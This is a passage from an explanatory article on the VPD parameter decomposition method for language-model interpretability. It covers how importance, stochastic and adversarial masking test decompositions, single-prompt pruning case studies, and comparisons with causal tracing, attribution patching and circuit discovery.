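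The definition of causal importance permits this outcome, since it requires only one sufficient set of parts. The omission would still matter to someone trying to erase a fact, because the backup route would keep producing it. A toy model can expose the omission because its builders know that both routes exist. The induction model could not have exposed it, because its two layers do different things and neither can replace the other.

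## How can an importance value be checked?

The correct importance values are known for a toy model but not for a real language model. For a real model, the available check is to ablate whatever the causal importance function marked as unimportant and see whether the model still makes the same predictions.

An ablation test catches only importances that are too low, because an importance that is too high makes the masks preserve more of the model than necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore judge a decomposition mainly by both the damage under harmful masks and the number of subcomponents with an importance above zero at a typical position (205 in their model). An ablation test also covers thousands of importances at once, so a failure doesn't reveal which of them is wrong.

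### Three ways to choose the masks

The tests all use the rule m = g + (1 − g)r and differ only in how they choose r.

| Test | Choice of r | Mask if g = 0 | Mask if g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance masking | 0 everywhere | 0 | 0.3 |
| Stochastic masking | A separate random draw for each mask | Random, from 0 to 1 | Random, from 0.3 to 1 |
| Adversarial masking | The most damaging values a search can find | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0.3 to 1 |

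Importance masking tests only one combination of masks. Earlier methods that learned masks for parts of a network relied on this kind of test, because they used the learned masks directly as the ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues think those masks would be very unlikely to pass an adversarial test, which may partially restore some of the removed parts.

Stochastic masking is stricter because it tries a new combination at every step. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues reasoned that every combination then has some chance of coming up. But that chance can be extremely small. If the output breaks only when 20 particular masks all fall below 0.1 at the same position, the probability is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. VPD's training run covered about 13 billion positions, so it would almost certainly miss this failure. Adversarial masking searches for such failures directly.

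### Two parts that cancel

The three tests give different results for two subcomponents that cancel each other out, such as one that adds 3 to a word's score and another that subtracts 3.

| First subcomponent | Second subcomponent | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | Off | 3 |
| Off | On | −3 |

If both have an importance of 0, importance masking removes both and produces no error. Random masks give an average squared error of 1.5, and the worst masks give 9. Marking only one as important raises the average to 3, because the other still varies. The error disappears completely only when both have an importance of 1, so VPD counts both as important.

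This follows from the "any combination" rule in the definition of causal importance, under which every set of parts that includes all the important ones must be enough to produce the output.

The rule can be too strict when two subcomponents belong to the same mechanism. VPD splits matrices into rank-one subcomponents and groups the ones that belong together only afterwards. If the two subcomponents above were halves of one rank-two mechanism, it would be natural to scale them by a common mask, and their effects would cancel at any strength. Separate masks can scale them differently, which breaks the cancellation and makes both look necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test stricter than it needs to be, and say it is unclear whether this causes serious problems in practice. Grouping the subcomponents during training would avoid this excess strictness.

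### The lookup table

The lookup table described earlier, in which every training text has its own component, would also pass a check that used importance masking alone. Suppose there are three texts, and the target model gives a score of 5 to the right answer for the first text. The invented numbers below show how much each component adds to that score.

| Component | Contribution on the first text | Importance on the first text |
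|---|---|---|
| Made for the first text | 5 | 1 |
| Made for the second text | −3 | 0 |
| Made for the third text | 2 | 0 |
| Everything left over | 1 | 0 |

The score is 5 when every mask equals its importance, and also when every mask is 1 (5 − 3 + 2 + 1 = 5). The decomposition therefore passes at both extremes, even though its components are unrelated to how the target model works. Intermediate combinations of masks show the problem, because they can give any score from 2 to 8.

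The same failure would make it impossible to combine explanations of different texts. Let S₁ be the set of components that explains the model's output on text x₁, and S₂ the set that explains its output on x₂. Bushnaq and colleagues want the two sets together to work on both texts:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂).

Here f(x | S) is the model's output on text x when only the components in S run. The any-combination rule guarantees both statements, because any component in S₂ but not in S₁ is unimportant on x₁ and can run at full strength there without changing the output. In the lookup table, the two explanations are each correct alone, but adding the second text's component changes the score on the first text from 5 to 2, which is wrong.

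If the rule works, making more subcomponents available shouldn't split the model into ever narrower pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training VPD with half, one, two and four times the usual number of subcomponents. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. (The figure of 9,972 given earlier uses a different cut-off.) Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same.

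In the same comparison on transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP with a large set of rarely active features, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. In one type of transcoder, 57 per cent of the features in a small version had more than one match in a version eight times as large. For VPD, the equivalent figure between the smallest and largest versions was 2.7 per cent. This is good evidence against a lookup table, which would use extra capacity to memorise more texts.

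### The remainder

In VPD, the difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents plays the same role as the leftover component in the lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues call this difference the delta component.

With the remainder included and every mask at 1, the decomposition reproduces the target model exactly. SPD had no remainder, only the faithfulness loss.

A remainder doesn't have to be a rank-one matrix, so it could hide a lot. But its importance is always 0, so the random and adversarial tests mask it like any other unimportant part, and the output gets worse if the model needs something in it. An extra loss also penalises its size. By the end of training, the average squared entry was 0.0000024, so a typical entry was about 0.0015. This penalty still made up about 24 of the total loss of 24.62, because its weight was ten million.

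### How the search finds harmful masks

Adversarial masking keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient ascent to change the values of r so that the error increases. After each step, it sets any r above 1 to 1 and any r below 0 to 0, so a mask can never fall below its importance.

For example, suppose the two cancelling subcomponents both have an importance of 0, their r values start at 0.6 and 0.5, and each step moves them by 0.1 in the direction that increases the error.

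| Step | First r | Second r | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.41 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 7.29 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 9.00 |

The search starts with almost no error and reaches the worst case in five steps.

A full search at every training step would take too much computation, so VPD keeps the values of r from one step to the next and improves them gradually, with three updates per step. Each of the 512 positions in each of the 64 texts in a batch has its own values, about 1.3 billion in total. The next step applies these values to a new batch of texts.

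With the published learning rate of 0.01, each update moves r by roughly 0.01, so a value needs about 33 training steps to go from 0 to 1. This allows masks that harm many texts to build up, but leaves little time for a mask that harms only one text to develop. The decomposition may learn to resist these particular masks while the search gets stuck and fails to find more harmful ones.

For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start a new search on every batch and give it more steps. They also use the same values of r for all the texts in the batch. Their notation drops the position as well as the text, which suggests one value per subcomponent for the whole batch. If so, the evaluation search sets 38,936 values, including one for each of the 24 remainders, and the same values have to cause damage across 65,536 tokens.

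The evaluation test is stricter because it searches for longer, but more lenient because its masks can't be tailored to a single text. If it also uses the same r at every position, it can't reproduce damage like that in the softmax example, which came from masking a key subcomponent differently at different positions.

### How much of the model survives

Bushnaq and colleagues first measured the decomposed model's cross-entropy on real text, which is its average error in predicting the next token (lower is better). They also report the share of pretraining compute recovered, meaning how far through its original training the target model was when its error matched the decomposed model's. All of these tests leave out the remainder.

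| Masks | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All masks at 1 | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Stochastic masking | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| 1 if importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 if importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance masking | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| 1 if importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The rise in cross-entropy from 2.71 to 2.99 seems small by one measure and large by the other. A cross-entropy of 2.71 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 15 tokens, and 2.99 to choosing among about 20, which seems a modest loss for a model running on about 205 subcomponents per position. However, the target model had already reached 2.99 after about 9,400 of its 100,000 training steps, so the score reflects nothing it learned in the other 90 per cent of training.

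Late training brings only small improvements, so the 0.01 rise in error from leaving out the remainder is equivalent to losing almost 18 per cent of the compute. The estimates of the compute needed to reach a given error may be slightly too high, because the learning rate was still high early in the original run. A shorter run that lowered it on schedule would probably have reached the same error sooner.

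Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one comparable figure. It comes from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features recovered 10 per cent of the compute. VPD decomposes every layer and recovers between 8 and 27 per cent, but on a far smaller model. The comparison also assumes that both models used their training compute about equally efficiently, so it's weak evidence for either method.

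Stochastic masking is a stricter test than importance masking because it checks more combinations, but it gives a better score because each combination leaves more of the model running. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 runs at half strength on average under stochastic masking, while importance masking removes it entirely. Random draws also almost never remove every unimportant part at once, so stochastic training rarely covers that case.

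Adversarial training seems to help with that case. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition with the same settings but without the adversarial loss, and compared the two at different values of r. The adversarial loss greatly improved the cross-entropy at small values of r, where the masks are close to the importances themselves. VPD's training never uses importance masking directly, so the resistance to harmful masks carried over to a test that wasn't part of training. They also found that without the adversarial loss, a search could find masks that did more damage than random ones.

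### What the worst masks do

The adversarial results use KL divergence from the target model's predictions. Each search covered 128 texts of 512 tokens.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the target model were certain of the next token, a KL divergence of 0.83 would mean the masked model gave that token a 44 per cent probability. A divergence of 3.84 would mean a probability of about 2 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues were surprised that text generated under 20-step masks isn't complete nonsense.

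The results for longer searches are much worse. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. The masked model's KL divergence at 160 steps is far higher, so it must be confidently predicting the wrong tokens. For comparison, Goodfire's edition of the paper reports that setting all of the target model's weight matrices to zero produces a KL divergence of about 67.

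The extra steps probably let the search adjust the masks more finely, not just move them further. Bushnaq and colleagues usually keep the number of steps times the step size at about 2. If they did here, each step was about 0.1 in the 20-step search and 0.006 in the 320-step search.

The training adversary reached a KL divergence of only 0.57 by the end of the run, while a fresh search in the final evaluation reached 0.93. One reason is that the training loss masks only a random subset of the matrices at a time. The gap is also consistent with the concern that the long-running search misses masks that a new search can find.

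### Do very small importances matter?

In the cross-entropy table, removing every subcomponent with an importance of 0.1 or less raises the error from 2.94 to 2.95. These small values therefore add little when every other mask is 0 or 1.

An intruder test suggests that many small importance values are noise. Like Cao and colleagues, Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to find the odd one out, in this case the only text on which a subcomponent wasn't important. Scores improved greatly when they ignored importances below 0.1. With this cut-off, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as the features of transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those of transcoders trained on the model's final output.

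A high score shows only that the texts have something in common. A subcomponent could be important on a coherent set of texts while its importance is wrongly 0 on many others.

The evidence for dropping small importances also comes from the most lenient kind of test. By the end of training, the heavy penalty on small importances strongly pushes a value of 0.1 towards 0. A value that remains may protect against random or harmful masks, which the comparison of 2.94 with 2.95 doesn't test. Running the adversarial search again with all the small importances set to 0 would show whether they provide this protection.

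### Does the answer depend on the test or the run?

A decomposition can also score well by adapting to one test. Bushnaq and colleagues checked for this by replacing the target model's MLPs in three ways. In the first, each replacement received the altered model's activations, including any errors from earlier replacements. In the second, it received the original model's activations. In the third, they replaced one MLP at a time.

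Transcoders trained for the second setup raised the cross-entropy by as little as 0.18 there, but by 2.9 to 3.5 in the first. Transcoders trained for the first had the opposite problem. VPD raised the error by 0.32 to 0.42 in all three. Its results were worse than the best transcoder's in the setup that transcoder was trained for, but they hardly depended on the setup. (These increases don't match the whole-model table, where the same rounding raised the error by only 0.23, so they're more useful for comparing setups than as absolute measures.)

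Another check is to repeat the decomposition from a different random starting point. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run and scored their similarity, with 1 meaning the same direction. The average score was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole rank-one matrices, it was only 0.28. Transcoders trained layer by layer were much more consistent, at 0.81 for one type and 0.61 for the other.

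So two runs find subcomponents that are related but far from identical. This limits what we can conclude from a single importance value, because the value belongs to a subcomponent that another run may not find. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suggest there may be a range of equally faithful decompositions instead of a single correct one.

### How much robustness is enough?

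The adversarial failures have two possible explanations. The simpler one is that some importances are too low, so the search removed or weakened parts that the model was using. The other is that the search combined thousands of tiny effects that are harmless in the normal model.

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the second explanation with models that store more circuits than they have neurons. Each input uses only a few circuits. The unused ones add a little interference, but their effects mostly cancel because they point in different directions. Suppose the correct output is 1, and 1,000 unused circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01, with equal probability.

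| Masks on the unused circuits | Total interference |
|---|---|
| All at 1 | Typically about 0.3 in either direction |
| All at 0 | 0 |
| Random | Typically about 0.2 in either direction |
| 1 for positive effects, 0 for negative effects | About 5 |

The case in the last row ruins the output, although no single circuit contributes more than 0.01. A completely strict test would force the function to mark all 1,000 circuits as important, so the explanation of this input would fail to isolate the few parts responsible for the output.

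Sharing masks across texts is meant to prevent this. Circuits with positive effects on one text will have a mix of positive and negative effects on another, so masks tailored to the first do little harm to the second. If one set of masks has to be used for 128 texts with independent interference, it can push the output in one direction by at most about 0.35 on average, instead of 5. The lower figure is close to the interference in the normal model.

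This makes it hard to blame VPD's worst results on random interference alone. The evaluation search shared its masks across 128 texts and still reached a KL divergence of 40.2. Real interference isn't independent from one text to the next, and later layers can amplify it, so the toy calculation doesn't set a firm limit. But if the same masks cause damage on many texts, that damage is systematic, which is what Bushnaq and colleagues want the test to detect. At least some of the importances are probably too low.

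Researchers could help separate the two explanations by finding harmful masks on one batch and applying them to new texts. If the damage mostly disappeared, that would mean the search had adapted to the details of the first batch. If it remained, the decomposition would have a general flaw.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest basing it on the ablations that people are likely to perform. Suppose someone wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology by ablating the subcomponents that are important only in biology texts. The model should behave as before on other texts. The person chose which subcomponents to ablate because of what they do in biology texts, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if that choice also lined up with the interference on a poem. If it did, the model would probably do worse only on that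 poem.

On this view, an explanation that leaves out the unused circuits is much shorter and still mostly faithful. It fails only for rare combinations of masks. That is a reasonable trade for someone planning a specific edit, who can test that edit directly on a wide range of texts.

It's less helpful for combining many explanations into an account of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues say it remains unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for that. The combinations involved are far from random, because each one restores every subcomponent that some other text needs. The researchers suggest directing the adversarial search towards such groups, using the subcomponents that are important on other texts in the same batch. This would test the combinations that matter most for joining explanations and leave the search less room to exploit random interference.

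## What is important for one particular prediction?

VPD's causal importance function marks every subcomponent the model needs for any of its predictions in a text. Someone who wants to know why the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" needs a shorter list. Even a simple prompt usually has hundreds of important subcomponents, and many of them help predict other words.

### Optimising importances for one output

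To get the shorter list, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and search for new importances on a single prompt. The trained function provides only the starting values. Gradient descent then directly adjusts a separate importance for each subcomponent at each position.

1. They run the trained function on the prompt. Subcomponents with an importance above 0 become candidates, and all others keep an importance of 0.
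2. They choose one output, such as the word "her" after "lost".
3. They minimise a weighted sum of two things: the error on that output under masking, and a penalty on the importances.
4. The candidates that still have an importance above 0 form the explanation.

Only the positions of "The", "princess" and "lost" can affect the prediction after "lost", because attention runs from left to right. With about 205 important subcomponents per position, these three positions would have roughly 600 candidates.

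The error can be the KL divergence from the target model's whole prediction at that position. In the case studies, however, the researchers used the cross-entropy of the chosen word, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. The cross-entropy is 0.53 for a probability of 0.586 and falls to 0 as the probability approaches 1. The penalty has the same form as in VPD's training, with a power of 0.3, so it again penalizes small importances heavily.

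In the main training run, sharing masks across texts stops the adversary from exploiting accidental interference. That isn't possible with a single prompt, so Bushnaq and colleagues instead let the adversary choose masks only for the candidates and give everything else random masks.

An adversary may be unnecessary at this stage, because the weights are now fixed and the optimisation can only select among existing parts, not create a new mechanism. To test this, the researchers also pruned each prompt with importance masking alone.

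### "The princess lost her crown"

The target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The table shows how that probability changes when only the surviving subcomponents count as important.

| Masks used for pruning | Subcomponents kept | Importance masking | Stochastic masking | Adversarial masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Importance masking only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

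Six subcomponents explain the prediction very well by the first two tests but fail completely under adversarial masking. Pruning with random masks alone kept 14 subcomponents, and adversarial masking reduced the prediction's probability to below 0.0005 for that set too.

The adversary probably accounts for most of the gap between 6 and 150. Some of the gap is due to the weight on the penalty, which was 1.0 for the small set and 0.09 for the large one. But on another prompt, discussed below, the weights differed only by a factor of two and the sets still had 14 and 158 members.

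To see how information moves through the surviving parts, Bushnaq and colleagues compute an attribution from each subcomponent c′ to each later subcomponent c:

attr(c′ → c) = (∂a_c / ∂a_c′)* × a_c′ × g_c′.

Here a is a subcomponent's inner activation and g is its importance. The asterisk means the gradient cannot pass through any other subcomponent, so the attribution measures only the direct effect. If a small change in c′ changes c half as much, and c′ has an inner activation of 4 and an importance of 1, the attribution is 2.

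The two strongest attributions to "her" come from two pathways, and the six-part set consists almost exactly of their main members.

| Pathway | At "princess" | At "lost" |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.mlp.up:327, 0.mlp.down:3473, 3.attn.v:676 | 3.attn.o:281 |
| Verb | none | 2.mlp.up:401, 2.mlp.down:773 |

The gender pathway starts in the first layer's MLP at "princess". One subcomponent there, 0.mlp.down:3473, is active on female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts such as scientific writing. In the last layer, a value subcomponent picks up the gender information, attention carries it to the next position, and an output subcomponent raises the probability of "her". Ablating that output subcomponent in the otherwise intact target model changed the top prediction to "his".

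The verb pathway stays at the token "lost". It includes 2.mlp.up:401, the subcomponent that distinguished the two uses of "like" in an earlier example. That subcomponent feeds 2.mlp.down:773, which is important when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, among other things. In the 150-part set, first-layer subcomponents that respond to verbs come before these two.

### Why six parts are enough for the answer

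The six parts can produce "her" so easily because importance masking switches off everything that might have produced a different word. In an example with invented numbers, the possible words are "her", "the" and "his". Part A adds 2 to the score for "her". Part B adds 3 to the score for "the", a common word after a verb, and part C subtracts 2 from that same score. The score for "his" stays at 0.

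| Parts running | Score for "her" | Score for "the" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A only | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| A and B | 2 | 3 | 0.26 |
| A and C | 2 | −2 | 0.87 |

If only A is marked as important, importance masking gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does. But the masks may also restore B without C, which makes "the" more likely than "her". Marking C as important prevents this, because "her" then has a probability of at least 0.67 however B is masked. The model relies on C, even though C never writes "her" and a search for the shortest path to the answer would leave it out. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly say that their six parts fail because they do nothing to suppress the pathways that lead to other words.

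Random masks often miss the problem. For example, when B and C are both at half strength, "her" has a probability of 0.74 because the two have weakened together.

The six parts also leave out how the model moves the information from "princess" to "lost". They include no query or key subcomponents, so attention is uniform over the three tokens so far, and "lost" receives a third of the value vector at "princess". That is enough in such a short sentence, but if "lost" were the thirtieth token, it would receive only a thirtieth. The 150-part set has a key subcomponent at "princess", 3.attn.k:145, which is important on almost every token. The model seems to move the information as part of a general tendency to attend to the previous word.

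The small set carries over to a similar sentence, "The lady lost her crown". The same six parts at the same positions again give "her" a probability of 0.895 under importance masking, but the probability is only 0.275 under stochastic masking. An explanation can therefore succeed on a new prompt and still be incomplete, at least when the test again removes everything outside the explanation.

Under importance masking, the 150-part set gives "her" a probability of 1.000, far above the target model's 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues cite scores above the target model's as a sign that the sets pruned without an adversary are unfaithful, but by that standard the 150-part set looks suspicious too. The cause is probably the cross-entropy loss, which penalises only a fall in the probability of "her". In the example above, part B lowers that probability, so removing it doesn't increase the loss. Under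 KL divergence, B would count as important because removing it changes the prediction. The 150 parts are best understood as what the model needs to make "her" likely, which isn't quite what it needs to make its actual prediction.

The adversarial score of 0.443 also comes from a search of only four steps, the same length as the search used in pruning. Longer searches did far more damage to the decomposition as a whole, and they might do the same here. Bushnaq and colleagues say that this set misses some of the relevant computation.

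The optimisation could also have kept too many parts. The researchers argue that all 150 probably play some role, since the optimisation would otherwise have removed them. But it may keep a part at full strength only to stop the adversary from using it. On a single prompt, the adversary can still combine many small, accidental effects among the roughly 600 candidates, and some of the 150 may matter only under such combinations. Ablating each of the 150 in the otherwise intact model, as the researchers did with the last part of the gender pathway, would help to identify those with an effect of their own, although it would miss backups.

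### "The prince lost his crown"

A matching sentence shows how much of an explanation depends on the prompt. After "The prince lost", the target model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Adversarial pruning keeps 160 subcomponents, which give "his" a probability of 1.000 under importance masking, 0.998 under stochastic masking and 0.383 under adversarial masking. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess set, 95 also appear in this set at the same position. The shared subcomponents include the verb pathway but not those that carry femaleness.

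Pruning with importance masking again keeps six parts. Four carry information from "prince" to "lost" through the first layer's MLP and the last layer's attention, as before. These four are less specific to one gender, responding in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it. When they ran the princess sentence with only the six parts from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his".

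That test is weak evidence for a default, because it relies on a small set that fails under adversarial masking. The earlier ablation is better evidence, because it removed only one subcomponent of the gender pathway and kept everything else, and the target model also switched to "his" on the princess sentence.

Each small set has two parts for the verb "lost", but they are different parts. The princess set has 2.mlp.up:401 and 2.mlp.down:773 from the third layer, while the prince set has 0.mlp.up:3063 and 0.mlp.down:1189 from the first. All four belong to the same longer pathway in the large princess set. So pruning with importance masking seems to keep whichever piece of a pathway is enough, and which piece it keeps can change between two nearly identical prompts. Someone comparing only the small sets might conclude that the model handles the verb differently in the two sentences.

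### Closing a bracket

A third prompt, "< u , v >", gives a more direct comparison between the masking tests. After "v", the target model predicts the closing bracket with a probability of 0.547, which requires carrying information about the opening bracket across three positions. Adversarial pruning keeps 158 subcomponents, while importance masking keeps 14.

Bushnaq and colleagues removed the second layer's attention output subcomponents at "v", first from the target model and then from the 158-part set.

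| Where they removed the attention outputs | Masks | Probability of ">" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | none | 0.015 |
| 158-part set | Importance masking | about 1.000 |
| 158-part set | Adversarial masking | 0.021 |

The target model clearly needs these subcomponents, but someone using importance masking would conclude that they make no difference. Removing everything outside the 158-part set also removes the pathways that compete with the closing bracket, so the remaining route through later layers is more than enough to predict it. This happens even in a set chosen with an adversary. What one concludes about a subcomponent therefore depends on how one tests the explanation, as well as on how one finds it.

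After the ablation in the second layer, the target model's top prediction was the end-of-text token, at only 0.056. This looks more like general disruption, so the ablation doesn't establish that the second layer supplies information about the bracket in particular. The same ablation in the third layer had a more specific effect. The probability of ">" fell to 0.02, while that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of "]" from 0.015 to 0.075, so the model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer identified the right kind.

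The surviving subcomponents suggest how the two layers work together. In the second layer, "v" attends to "<" partly through the general previous-token mechanism and partly through 1.attn.k:119, the key subcomponent for punctuation and other boundaries. The survival of 1.attn.k:119 under adversarial pruning is some causal evidence for the earlier suggestion that the model uses boundary attention to close brackets. The information that reaches "v" then helps trigger a third-layer query for an opening delimiter. The 14-part set highlights a shorter route, in which the third layer's attention picks up the bracket and the MLPs of the last two layers turn it into a prediction. Such a set can be a useful guide to the main pathway, but it omits the second-layer step that helps direct the third layer's attention to the bracket.

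### Causal tracing

Before parameter decomposition, researchers had already developed several ways to find what matters for one prediction. Most of them change activations instead of weights.

In causal tracing, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran a model three times on a factual prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". The first run is normal. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer. The third run has the same noise, but they restore the activation vector at one position and layer to its value from the first run. The indirect effect of that vector is the rise in the probability of the correct answer:

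indirect effect = P(answer with noise and one restored vector) − P(answer with noise).

They applied this to 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the outputs of individual MLPs had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs this way raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs raised it by up to 1.6.

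Each vector belongs to one position, so causal tracing measures each position in a prompt separately. To average over prompts of different lengths, Meng and colleagues grouped positions by their role, such as the last token of the subject. These averages can hide exceptions such as "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi Electric", where the decisive tokens were "Windows" and "Mitsubishi" rather than the last token of the subject.

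Restoring and ablating also test different things. Suppose either of two vectors can supply the answer. Restoring either one brings the answer back, so both look important, but ablating only one doesn't change the answer, so neither looks important. Causal tracing finds places from which the model can recover the answer, whereas VPD's pruning looks for a set of parts that preserves the answer when other parts change.

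Later studies have kept the basic procedure. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) replaces the subject with another, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, instead of adding noise, because noise can produce internal states that don't occur on natural text. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses noise and finds a similar pattern in four masked diffusion models, a newer type, with important sites at the subject's last token and where the answer appears.

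### Attribution patching

Replacing activations one at a time takes a forward pass for each. Covering every neuron at every position could take 2.7 billion passes for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these replacements at once. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) examined where the estimates go wrong.

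They start from two prompts, such as one that asks for Barcelona's country and another that asks for Beijing's. The true effect of an activation is the change in the output when its value on the first prompt gives way to its value on the second. The estimate is

effect ≈ (value on second prompt − value on first prompt) × gradient.

Queries, keys, values, head outputs and neurons each count as separate components at every token position. The two prompts match token by token, so each activation in one has a counterpart in the other.

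One source of error is saturated attention, where gradients understate the effect of changing a query or key, as in the earlier softmax example. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the softmax with the new query or key and use the gradient only for the steps after the softmax. On a factual prompt in a 12-billion-parameter model, this correction produced most of the improvement for attention.

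The other error arises when an activation affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true total. One way to catch such cases is to block the gradient through one layer at a time, compute a new estimate each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

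These corrections make it easier to find activations that have a large effect on their own, but they don't establish which activations are sufficient together. Kramár and colleagues' check for missed activations is closer to VPD's stochastic test. They replace random subsets of the activations whose estimated effects are low, and use the results to put a statistical limit on the largest effect among them. But the limit applies to single activations, so it can't rule out a harmful combination of many small effects.

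### Circuits that keep positions apart

Circuit discovery selects a set of connections that should together reproduce a behaviour. Haklay and colleagues showed that pooling positions can distort this selection, as described earlier. They instead score each connection between positions separately. For example, the key at the first position may matter to an attention head at the third position but not at the fourth. They estimate the key's effect at the third position by replacing it, recomputing the attention there, and using a gradient for the rest of the model.

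Scores can't be averaged by position number alone when prompts differ in length. "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and a sentence about the Black Plague have the same structure, but their years fall at different positions. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. They add up the scores within each span and average the sums over the prompts.

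The choice of spans affects the result. On the task with years, the better schemes separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two. A language model that had no information about the target model put all four digits in one span, and the resulting small circuits were less faithful. When the researchers told it which tokens influenced the target model's output, its spans worked about as well as those people designed. However, every prompt must contain the same spans in the same order. Positive and negative scores can also still cancel within a span.

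The main differences between the methods concern what they change and how they compare positions.

| Method | What changes | Treatment of positions | Prompts of different lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, Meng and colleagues | Activations return to normal after noise on the subject | Separate in each prompt, averaged by role | Matched by role, such as last subject token |
| Attribution patching, Kramár and colleagues | Activations take their values from a second prompt | Separate | The two prompts match token by token |
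| Position-aware circuits, Haklay and colleagues | Connections carry values from altered prompts | Separate between spans, summed within them | Matched by labelled spans |
| VPD pruning, Bushnaq and colleagues | Weights run at reduced strength | Separate | No matching, because each prompt has its own importances |

VPD's pruning avoids the problem of length only because it works on one prompt at a time. The prince and princess sentences were easy to compare because their corresponding words are in the same positions. Comparing explanations of longer, less regular texts would require something like labelled spans.

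### Are circuits found without an adversary unfaithful?

Bushnaq and colleagues believe the problem they found with small sets affects much of the circuit literature. They expect it wherever researchers use masks to find an important subset of a network but don't test that subset against adversarial masks.

Common measures of success would not reveal the problem. Haklay and colleagues use two such measures: soft faithfulness is the circuit's score on the task divided by the full model's score, and hard faithfulness is whether both predict the same final token. With the probability of "her" as the score, the six princess parts would have a soft faithfulness of 0.895/0.586, or about 1.5, under importance masking. They would also pass the hard test.

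The direct evidence is narrower than the claim. It comes from a few short prompts in one small model. The researchers fitted each set to a single prompt and didn't run an adversary against a published circuit. Haklay and colleagues used 500 examples to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it, so a circuit that exploits one sentence would probably do badly. But more examples don't remove the problem if every test switches off the same competing pathways.

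It also matters what replaces the parts outside the circuit. Importance masking removes them, along with their influence on other words. Many circuit researchers instead give those parts their values from a similar prompt. For the princess sentence, the values could come from "The prince lost". The pathways for other words would then keep running, and the circuit for "her" would have to outweigh them. This makes the princess failure less likely, but it still tests only one combination of settings. A circuit could pass with all the outside parts switched to the second prompt and fail with half of them switched.

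The methods compared above predate the VPD paper, but they suggest a possible objection to its adversarial masks, which can push a model into states that no text would cause. A circuit that breaks only in such states may still describe how the model handles real sentences. Kramár and colleagues avoid activation values that the model never produces by defining effects with a second prompt, and the study of Mamba swaps subjects for a similar reason. Bushnaq and colleagues partly accept the objection when they suggest basing the required robustness on ablations that people are likely to perform.

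The bracket example limits the objection, because removing one layer's attention outputs is an ordinary experiment. Importance masking predicted a probability of about 1.000 for it instead of the correct 0.015. Anyone who wants to use a circuit to predict the effect of an edit needs it to be accurate in such cases.

The claim of unfaithfulness is therefore strongest for methods that learn masks and delete everything else, and less certain for those that use values from a second prompt. *CircuitKIT* (2026) makes circuits easier to compare by combining thirteen discovery algorithms, six diagnostics and matched baselines in one library, but it does not settle this question. A direct test would keep a published circuit's parts unchanged and search for the most harmful way to switch only some of the outside parts to values from the second prompt. If the circuit's prediction held up under these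 switches on new examples, the claim would not apply to that circuit.

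## Does counting token by token miss computations used on most tokens?

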